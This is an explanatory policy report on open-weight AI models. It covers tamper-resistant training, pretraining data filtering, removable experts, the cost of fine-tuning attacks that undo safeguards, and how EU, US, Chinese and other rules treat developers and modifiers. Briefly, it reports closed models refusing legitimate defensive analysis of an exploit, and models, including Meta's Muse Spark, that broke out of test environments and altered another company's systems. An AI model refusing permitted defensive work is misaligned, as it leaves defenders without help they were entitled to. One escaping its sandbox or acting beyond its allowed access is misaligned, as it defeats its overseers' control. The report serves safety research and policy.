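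Marginal risk therefore helps in judging one developer's decision, but it is a poor guide to whether society can cope with all the releases together. Kapoor and colleagues allow for different baselines, including hypothetical ones. An evaluator could compare a new model with today's alternatives and with those available on a fixed date, such as January 2025. The second comparison would show how much risk had built up since then, but not how much of it came from open models alone.

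### The benefits of open weights

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework provides no way to weigh risks against benefits. It also leaves out the downsides of not releasing a model, and risks that nobody has thought of yet. An estimate of marginal risk, whether high or low, is therefore not enough to decide whether to release a model.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how open weights can help defenders. Brookings reports that staff first asked Claude Opus and Fable to help analyse the attack, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an exploit like launching one. Staff then used Nvidia's compressed version of GLM-5.2, which helped them work out what had happened. *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model also helped contain the attack.

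The model that helped was itself derived from another model. The developer of a closed model could offer approved defenders a less restricted version, but a company under attack may not have time to apply for access.

Running a model locally has practical advantages besides keeping data private. Brookings points out that a rescue drone can't always wait for an answer from a distant server, and that a local model keeps working when the internet fails.

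With open weights, researchers can repeat an experiment on the exact version they studied. This may be impossible with closed models, because companies regularly retire them. Safeguards can also get in the way of legitimate research. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a study that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed. But some research requires more than the weights. For example, researchers also need the training data to find out whether it caused a model's bias.

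Open weights also spread power more widely. The developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may do for all its users, whereas people who have the weights can make different choices. If many companies depend on one model, they may share its faults. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to the Meltdown and Spectre attacks, which affected many computers because so many relied on the same makers' processors. Brookings adds that a few dominant AI companies could shape regulation to keep competitors out. However, open weights do little to reduce concentration among chip makers, because people still need chips to run the models.

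These benefits differ greatly between models. A general language model can help hospitals, researchers and defenders, while an image generator fine-tuned on images of a child's abuse has no legitimate use. Kapoor and colleagues think that stopping the spread of general image models is mostly infeasible, because many run on a phone or laptop. They consider it feasible and justified to crack down on the distribution of models tailored for making nonconsensual sexual images.

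## Can safeguards survive modification?

Open weights would carry less risk if a model's safeguards still worked after someone modified the model. Gaps in testing would also matter less. Evaluators can't test most modified versions, but fewer of the untested ones will have a dangerous ability if restoring it takes a lot of money, data or skill.

A safeguard can be useful even if it wouldn't stop a determined attacker. Even training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and a safeguard that withstood only this accidental weakening would make many derivative models safer.

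Developers can train a finished model to resist tampering, or they can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. Filtering has held up much better in tests.

### Training a finished model to resist tampering

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so a little fine-tuning can get the model to share it again. Tamper-resistant training tries to prevent this. The developer often fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples, measures how harmful the copy becomes, and adjusts the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would have less effect.

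Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands very long attacks, but Casper and colleagues found that even the best defences last only several hundred steps when other people attack them. (A step is one update of the model's weights, based on a small batch of training examples.) Unlearning can also be reversed. In *Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) cite research that did so with fewer than 100 examples.

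In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, searching for the best settings for each attack on each model. They scored the models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, since an attacker has little use for a model that has lost its general knowledge. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, including five that researchers had hardened against such attacks.

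They also applied seven published defences to three models of about 8 billion parameters, and most made little difference. Two defences cut the Llama models' general knowledge scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, and the models still gave harmful answers after an attack. TAR, one of the more promising defences, lowered the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

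The defences did better against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. That might protect a company that fine-tunes on data with a few bad examples. Against the full-strength attack, scores were at least 0.82 with every tuned defence.

Researchers are still proposing new methods. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes one that tries to block the learning itself. Fine-tuning changes a weight in proportion to its gradient, a measure of how much the error would change if the weight did. For certain weights, the gradient is

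c × φ′(u) × h

Here h is the input, u is the input multiplied by the weights, φ′ is the slope of a fixed curve, and c collects the other factors. The slope is 0.5 when u is 0 but only about −0.0004 when u is −10. The method pushes u far below zero for the weights that matter most to the forbidden ability, so fine-tuning barely moves them. An attacker who knew about this might be able to reset those weights first, so the method needs the kind of outside testing that earlier defences failed.

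### Deep Ignorance

The best-known test of filtering training data is *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, using all the data for one model and removing most of the material on dangerous biology for the others.

The filter had two stages. First, a language model was used to list key terms from 24,453 documents on relevant biology. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of those terms and were kept without further checks. A small classifier, trained on documents labelled by experts and a language model, was then used to select which of the rest to remove. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computing as training the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about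 8% of the pretraining documents.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, but found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of its questions right. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On general benchmarks, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model.

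The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards.

They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text to simulate harmless adaptation. The filtered models' scores on dangerous biology didn't rise. The comparison safeguard, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, quickly stopped working. This may be the more important result for untested derivatives, because harmless fine-tuning is so common.

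Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking reduced the models' ability to answer these questions, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no model withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together.

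It isn't clear how much this weakness matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper can also read it. But a model could explain the paper to someone who doesn't understand it. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search the literature better than non-experts do, so a model without background knowledge may also use documents less effectively. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

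The researchers also tried adding false information about dangerous biology to the training data. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it taught them to guess better.

Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. It works less well for general behaviour, such as writing abusive text, which requires no specialist facts. The evidence for biology is also limited, because the models were small by current standards and had no chat training, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the original WMDP biology questions right.

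### Why filtering did so little for gpt-oss

OpenAI halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, but this made little difference to the model's biology scores, most likely because the company removed too little. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o, and a large model could still learn plenty from the remaining data.

An experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) supports this. The researchers trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. When even a small share of the Spanish stories slipped past the filter, the models became much better at Spanish.

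A filter that misses very little will also remove a lot of harmless text. According to Shilov and colleagues, the *Deep Ignorance* classifier could catch 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A developer that wants its model to be good at medicine has a reason to filter less strictly.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tries to reduce this drawback by removing individual words or parts of words instead of whole documents. It argues that filtering is the safer option while post-training safeguards remain weak.

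Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used some of the removed documents to make models worse at a subject. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical text, making the model worse at predicting it. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on to match an unfiltered one. At about 1 billion parameters, a model that had only been filtered needed 0.10 million tokens, while one trained with the reversed steps needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so the method may work better still in larger ones.

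### Modules that a developer can withhold

Filtering leaves the developer without a full-strength model for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. Several groups have tried to train one model and confine the dangerous knowledge to a part that the developer can remove before publishing the weights.

Shilov and colleagues reserved some of a model's parameters for biology. When the model trained on a biology article, only those parameters changed, and the researchers set them to zero at the end. This removal was about as hard to undo as strict filtering. Its main advantage was that labelling mistakes did less harm, because biology articles that the classifier had missed still mostly changed the reserved parameters.

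In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion parameters, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data, and both methods worked better in larger models. But they only tested attacks that used about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, and they expect a larger attack to recover some of the removed ability.

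Both methods require training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead started with finished mixture-of-experts models of 26 to 35 billion parameters. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. The researchers added eight new experts to each layer and trained the router to send hazardous material to them. They then deleted the new experts and used a little ordinary unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge that remained.

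On Alibaba's Qwen3.5, this lowered the WMDP biology score from 83.2% to 32.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The general knowledge score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Putting the experts back raised the biology score to 80.8%, so a developer would have to guard the removed experts as carefully as it guards a closed model.

Jin and colleagues also report that the biology score rose only to 42.8% after 250 million tokens of further training, while the score of a model treated with a standard unlearning method rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. They trained the model with the removable experts in place and took them out afterwards, so the experts absorbed much of what the model relearned. Someone who downloads the published version doesn't have those experts, so any training would change the weights that remain. The training data also left out life-science material. The experiment shows that a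 developer can keep improving a model before release without bringing back most of the hazard, but it didn't test an attack on the released model.

### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses from its training data and still sell a good programming assistant, but it can't remove the material on programming. Fixing a security flaw takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting one, and Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open problem for filtering. Bengio and colleagues add that strong coding skills are commercially valuable, so developers have little incentive to limit them.

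Hacking also depends less on facts that a filter could remove. Wallace and colleagues found that weak general skills were the main limit on gpt-oss's hacking, and developers want to improve those skills anyway. An attacker can also often give the model the target's source code, much as the *Deep Ignorance* researchers supplied the missing abstract.

Removable experts lowered Qwen3.5's score on WMDP's hacking questions from 57.6% to 28.2%. But those questions are multiple-choice, and Jin and colleagues didn't test whether the model could still write code or build an exploit. Hacking knowledge also seemed to overlap with other skills. Removing it from Google's Gemma 4 cut the model's score on school maths problems from 71.4% to 53.6%, though later training reversed most of the drop.

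### What it costs to undo a safeguard

The studies above measure durability in training tokens.

| Study | Parameters | Safeguard | Tokens of fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Filtering | 0.10 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Filtering and suppression | 2.09 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Unlearning | 13 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Strict filtering | 92 million |
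| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Removable parameters | 92 million |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Filtering | up to 305 million |

Comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies. Filtering looks about 3,000 times as durable in the last row as in the first, but the tests were very different. Glarou and Jaggi counted a safeguard as undone once the model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, which a model can partly achieve by picking up the papers' style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions.

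Even the largest figure in the table is cheap in money. A common estimate of the computing needed to train a model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

An attack that trains a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. A high-end processor can do this in about ten hours, which costs around $40 at $4 an hour. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the cost at about $50, based on how long the original attacks took. The same attack on a model with 70 billion parameters would cost roughly $430.

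Those 305 million tokens are less than 0.1% of the model's original training data. The number of fine-tuning steps is also a poor guide to how many people a safeguard will stop. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands.

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Developers usually release such models with open weights, and people could misuse them to help design dangerous viruses. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins, which made the larger ones clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80.

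An attacker's main expense may be data. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and think that collecting good training material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless substitute. But they don't know how good the data has to be, and it is much easier to get when the missing data is public, as it was for the viral proteins.

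No matter how much it takes to restore a model's dangerous capabilities, only one group has to do it before everyone else can download the restored model for free. Durable safeguards can therefore greatly reduce the number of derivatives that become dangerous by accident or through a casual attempt, but they do much less to limit the spread of a version that a skilled team has restored and shared.

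## What do laws require of developers and of those who modify models?

A skilled team can soon get past safeguards built into a model's weights, yet for most altered models, no one has a legal duty to test what they can do. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models, including open-weight ones, to evaluate them, but this requirement applies to almost no one who modifies a model. US federal tests are voluntary and reportedly exclude open-weight models. China's binding rules mostly cover services offered to the public.

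### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, but the Commission will follow the guidelines when it enforces the rules.

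A model normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters typically takes about that much computing. Uploading the weights to a public site for download in the EU counts as putting the model on the market, even if the model is free. The company that made the model, not the hosting platform, is then its "provider".

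A provider must write technical documentation that includes the results of its own tests, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also tell companies that build on the model about the model's abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties requires the provider to test for dangerous capabilities.

Under the EU AI Act, the duty to test applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of these models must evaluate them (including through adversarial testing), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models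 from theft. Protection from theft has little effect once the weights are public, because anyone can download them.

The guidelines count the computing used in training, not parameters alone. By the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens, a model with 70 billion parameters reaches 10²⁵ operations after about 24 trillion tokens. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, says that any frontier model with at least 70 billion parameters has the full systemic-risk duties, but the guidelines contain no such rule.

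A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of expecting to cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. It can contest the classification by arguing that its model isn't among the most advanced, but not by pointing to its safeguards. This is a sensible rule for open-weight models, because other people can remove the safeguards.

The threshold can still miss models that are worth testing. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-120b reports 2.1 million processor-hours of training. If those were Nvidia H100 processors running at half their peak speed, as the guidelines assume in a similar example, the training took about

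2.1 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second × 0.5 ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a little over a third of the threshold. The total could be higher, because the Commission also counts the computing used to generate private training data. But on this estimate, gpt-oss wouldn't have met the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, and the Act wouldn't have required OpenAI to run its worst-case tests.

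Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Those that don't follow it must show compliance another way, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Özcan and colleagues report that the Code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. It encourages their developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model.

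Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ specifies that adversarial testing must include fine-tuning. A provider might try to satisfy the duty by attacking the released model only with prompts, which would miss much of what altered versions can do. But the Act also requires "state-of-the-art tools", so the AI Office could argue that testing with prompts alone is not enough.

### The limits of the open-source exemption

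Releasing a model under a free and open-source licence removes only some of these duties. The provider doesn't have to write documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and a provider based outside the EU doesn't have to appoint a representative there. Providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

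Many open-weight models don't qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. The licence has to let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. The European Commission rules out licences that forbid commercial use or, like Meta's Llama licences, require extra permission above a certain number of users.

Developers can include proportionate safety terms that restrict especially risky uses. They can also verify who downloads the model, as long as they don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. It is unclear how the Commission would treat GLM-5.3's licence, which requires a security review only from very large companies that want to offer the model as a service. This requirement looks like a safety term, but it also resembles the size limits that the guidelines reject.

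The Act exempts providers of open models from some documentation on the grounds that these models are already transparent. Anyone can inspect an open model's architecture, but the exempted documentation would also cover how the provider tested the model and what it found, which nobody can learn from the weights.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly alters its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, the Commission uses the amount of computing:

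computing used for the modification ÷ computing used to train the original > 1/3

In full fine-tuning, the number of parameters is the same in the numerator and denominator, so it cancels out and the test depends only on the number of training tokens. Someone who fully fine-tunes a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need to use more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²⁵ operations for an original with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

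Suppose someone fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens, about as many as the *Deep Ignorance* researchers used to attack their filtered models. This takes

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations

At $4 per processor-hour, that costs a little over $400. The table shows how much more training it would take to become a provider.

| Original model | Threshold (operations) | Multiple of the example | Approximate cost |
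| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on 15 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 17,000 | $7 million |
| Computing unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 26,000 | $11 million |
| Computing unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 265 | $110,000 |

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may cross the threshold now, but expects more to do so as people use more computing power to modify models. There is a good case for a high threshold, because most modified models are probably harmless and a duty to document every one would fall largely on hobbyists and small companies.

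A modifier who crosses the threshold usually has to document only the modification and its training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, evaluate the new version and reduce its risks.

### What the modifier rule leaves untested

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the modification is. Removing a model's refusals takes very little training, and merging models or editing their weights directly may take none. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would have needed about 600 times as many tokens to reach the legal threshold.

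A well-funded modifier might cross the threshold. A third of the computing used to train gpt-oss would cost about $1.4 million at $2 per processor-hour, and OpenAI assumed that its hypothetical attacker had millions of dollars. But criminals won't notify the Commission, so the rule matters mainly for legitimate companies.

Smaller modifications can also add up. If four companies in turn each train a model further, using 30% of the computing that went into the original, the last version will have had more than twice as much training as the original, but no single company will have passed the one-third mark.

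The guidelines leave some room for exceptions, because the test is whether the model has changed significantly, and the amount of compute used is only an indication of that. The Commission could argue that a modification that used little compute changed a model's systemic risk. However, its FAQ says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and ties those circumstances to the one-third threshold. A company that relied on the FAQ would have a strong defence.

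The original provider keeps its duties. The Commission set the threshold partly because a provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change a model's systemic risk. This implies that it can foresee the effects of some smaller modifications, and a thorough provider would test them. If the original model has no systemic risk, the Act doesn't require anyone to test it, or a small modification of it, for dangerous capabilities.

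Other parts of the Act apply no matter how little someone has changed a model. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The ban addresses the best-documented harm from altered models, though enforcing it depends on finding the people responsible.

From August 2028, companies that build AI into regulated products, such as medical devices, will also have duties for high-risk systems. These duties mostly concern the product's intended use, so a hospital's supplier could comply fully without learning how an attacker could use its modified model.

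### The Commission's powers since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models itself, and order providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's original R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

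An order to withdraw an open-weight model would not remove existing copies, so evaluation before release would be more useful. But the Act's wording makes this difficult. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), another Chinese legal commentary, points out that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development before they reach the market. It is therefore unclear whether the duties apply to a model that a company is still testing internally. In practice, the AI Office can learn about a model before release because providers must notify it when they expect to cross 10²⁵ operations, and the Office encourages them to cooperate during training.

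Huxiu reports that the AI Office has begun to use its powers, sending its first requests for information to more than 30 providers in August, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The first request concerned systemic risks and followed the summer's incidents in which models broke out of their test environments. Those incidents mostly involved closed models, so the requests are little guide to how the Commission would treat a dangerous derivative of an open-weight model.

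It also has few staff for this work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

高 describes three ways for outsiders to report problems: a public complaints tool, a channel for companies that build on a model, and a channel for whistleblowers. A company that finds a dangerous ability in its own altered version of a model can therefore report the original provider if it suspects a breach. The Act doesn't generally require this, because the duty to report serious incidents falls on providers of models with systemic risk.

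### The US federal government

US federal policy has never required developers to test open weights before publishing them. A 2023 order by President Biden introduced safety standards and reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. In 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government not to restrict open weights but to monitor their risks. At the time, no open-weight model could build exploits as GLM-5.3 now can.

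The current administration finished a voluntary framework for testing new models in August 2026. People familiar with the framework told the Wall Street Journal that it applies to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and exempts open-weight models from American companies (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). They also said the definition of "state-of-the-art" was loose enough for companies and the White House to disagree about which models it covers.

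Outsiders couldn't check these details as of September, because the White House hadn't published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The exemption can produce odd results. MacCarthy's example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1 is closed, and during testing it reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. If both versions were good enough at hacking to qualify, the framework would cover version 1.1, which Meta can still switch off, but exempt version 1.2, which Meta couldn't switch off after release. Ramkumar's sources thought that Meta's models might not qualify either way.

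MacCarthy calls the framework "voluntary in name only" because a company that refuses to take part risks export controls or some other intervention. This pressure would be weaker on open-weight developers even without the exemption, since the government has less power over weights that are already public.

### What export controls can reach

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which technologies need an export licence. In January 2025 it added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to its list, but not open weights (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*). In May 2025 the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule. BIS formally removed the category for model weights in November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

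BIS can still act against a particular company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, and the government later lifted the order.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the order probably lacked a sound legal basis, because someone who sends prompts to a model never receives the underlying technology. Giving someone access to the weights probably does count as releasing the technology. But the export rules exempt widely disseminated software, which would probably include published weights.

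To use export controls against an American open-weight model, the US government would have to act before the developer published the weights. It would probably have a stronger argument than it had against Anthropic's online service, though a court might see publication as protected speech. It couldn't use export controls this way against a Chinese developer, which doesn't export anything from the United States when it publishes its own weights.

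Export controls can affect foreign developers more through hardware. The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100 processors. The rule could slow the training of a new frontier model, but it would do almost nothing to stop the fine-tuning of an existing one, which needs far less computing.

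The US government could also put a Chinese developer on the Entity List, which restricts what others may export to it. A panel of US agencies approved adding DeepSeek, but the administration held off to avoid friction with China, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A listing wouldn't by itself stop Americans from downloading DeepSeek's weights. As of October, the United States had no general commercial ban on Chinese open-weight models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A Senate defence bill would keep such models and their derivatives out of the military, but it isn't law.

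### State laws

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The law relies on disclosure and doesn't prescribe particular tests, so a developer could comply without training its model for harmful tasks as a test.

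Huxiu notes that SB 53 counts the computing used for later training toward a model's total. Read literally, this could mean that anyone who fine-tunes a model above the threshold creates another model above it, however small the change. The EU's rule instead compares the computing used for the new training with that used for the original. But SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so they would rarely affect people who modify models.

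New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar disclosure duties on large developers. Illinois has gone further by explicitly covering the development of models as well as their release, according to Huxiu. The main disclosure duties in these state laws still begin at deployment, though risk assessments of internal use and annual outside audits provide some indirect control before then.

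### China

The binding rules that Özcan and colleagues found in China in July 2025 were the 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. These cover both open and closed models, but focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with much less emphasis on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour.

The Interim Measures regulate services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that runs a public chatbot on a modified Qwen model is responsible for that service, however little it changed the model. In this respect the Measures are broader than the EU's modifier rule. But they offer little protection against someone who runs a dangerous derivative privately, and because they focus on content, a model could pass the required checks and still be very good at hacking.

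China also has a national AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026. It is guidance and has no penalties of its own. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, wants developers of open-source models to work more closely with the communities that use them. The committee also recommends clearer rules on disclosing risks, prohibited uses and who is responsible for security.

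Chinese developers may also face limits on sending frontier weights abroad. Huxiu warns that companies that commit to EU rules could trigger such restrictions at home. Strict limits could prevent a company from publishing weights at all, because it can't keep people in other countries from downloading a public file.

### The UK, Japan and South Korea

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that the UK had no legal framework aimed at open-weight advanced AI, although they expected a bill that year. AISI tests leading models, but developers don't have to cooperate. British criminal law covers some uses of altered models, including making child sexual abuse images.

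Japan's 2025 AI law promotes the technology and asks companies to cooperate with the government, but it sets no fines for those that don't. Japan's AI Safety Institute needed no legal power to test GLM-5.3 because the model's weights were public.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires risk assessment and mitigation for AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Most of the models that people adapt fall below that threshold. The act also requires large foreign companies to appoint a representative in the country.

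### How the regimes compare

| | Who must test | Are derivatives covered? | If the developer is abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Providers of models with systemic risk | As new models, only above about a third of the original computing | Same duties if the model is on the EU market |
| US (federal) | Nobody; some closed-model developers volunteer | No | Reportedly outside the review |
| China | Providers of some public services, mainly for content | Yes, when part of a public service | Authorities can order action against foreign services |
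| UK | Nobody | No | AISI can test public weights |

The EU is the only one of the four that requires a foreign developer to test its open weights for systemic risks, but it has limited means of enforcing this. A fine based on turnover is a serious threat to Alibaba, which sells cloud services in Europe, but much less of a threat to a small laboratory that has no European customers and publishes its weights for free.

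If a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU market, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The company might then have to evaluate a frontier model it didn't train, without access to the training data or the developer's earlier tests.

Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model with systemic risk and doesn't exclude the EU. A developer in Brazil fine-tunes it on 300 million tokens of biology papers and uploads the result to Hugging Face, and firms in Germany and Texas build products on the new version. Under EU law, the Chinese company must have evaluated the original. The Brazilian developer's fine-tuning falls far below the one-third threshold. The German firm may have duties for its product, but it doesn't have to find out what the biology training added to the model. The Texan firm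 has no federal duty to test the model either. All four could follow these rules without anyone checking whether the new version had become more dangerous.

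## What release rules and international arrangements have been proposed?

Most proposals focus on what happens before a developer publishes a model's weights, when it can still decide not to. Others would place duties on people who host or alter models, or have governments test models together. Opponents of new limits think many of these rules would weaken defenders and give other countries more influence.

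### Deciding whether to publish the weights

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a framework for this decision. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four things:

- deployment environment: where people will run the model, and what oversight exists there
- threat source: who might misuse the model, and what else might go wrong
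- enabling capability: how much a well-resourced group could get out of the weights, including by fine-tuning
- societal resilience: how well society can withstand the resulting harm and recover from it

A release crosses the threshold when the first three together create more risk than society can absorb. The developer then puts the model in the green, yellow or red zone. A model belongs in the green zone only if its uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions would also be acceptable. To show this, a developer would have to look for abilities that refusals hide and abilities that a little training would bring out. In the yellow zone, the developer can restrict downloads to approved users or offer the model through an API while evaluating the weights. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, only defences outside the model can help.

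Because resilience counts, the same model could be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable next year, once defenders have fixed the flaws it can exploit. That is sensible, but a developer still has to decide whose resilience to consider. Published weights reach every country at once, and a small clinic is usually easier to attack than a large bank. A developer that goes by the best-defended targets will set the threshold too high to protect everyone else.

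The main objection to the framework is that it gives no formula for combining the four dimensions, so developers have to make an overall judgment. Two honest developers could put the same model in different zones, and a developer in a hurry to publish could be too optimistic about resilience. But a precise formula would be hard to justify with so little evidence, and outsiders can at least ask a developer how it judged each dimension.

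Tse and colleagues want outside audits for open-weight models that surpass the best closed models, but only standard tests and shared guidance for those that match them. No open-weight model has yet surpassed the best closed ones in outside tests of hacking, so by that measure the rule wouldn't have required an audit of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Özcan and colleagues are more concerned that each developer sets its own standard, so one company can withhold a model's weights while another publishes those of a similar model. They point out that in 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. They acknowledge that those benchmarks don't measure the same thing as Anthropic's undisclosed tests.

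Under one proposal, government institutes would develop common thresholds and tests. Most models would stay open. If a model exceeded a threshold but was valuable to science, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. Medical researchers already get access to sensitive data this way through UK Biobank and dbGaP, an American genetic database. Other users could work with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the weights.

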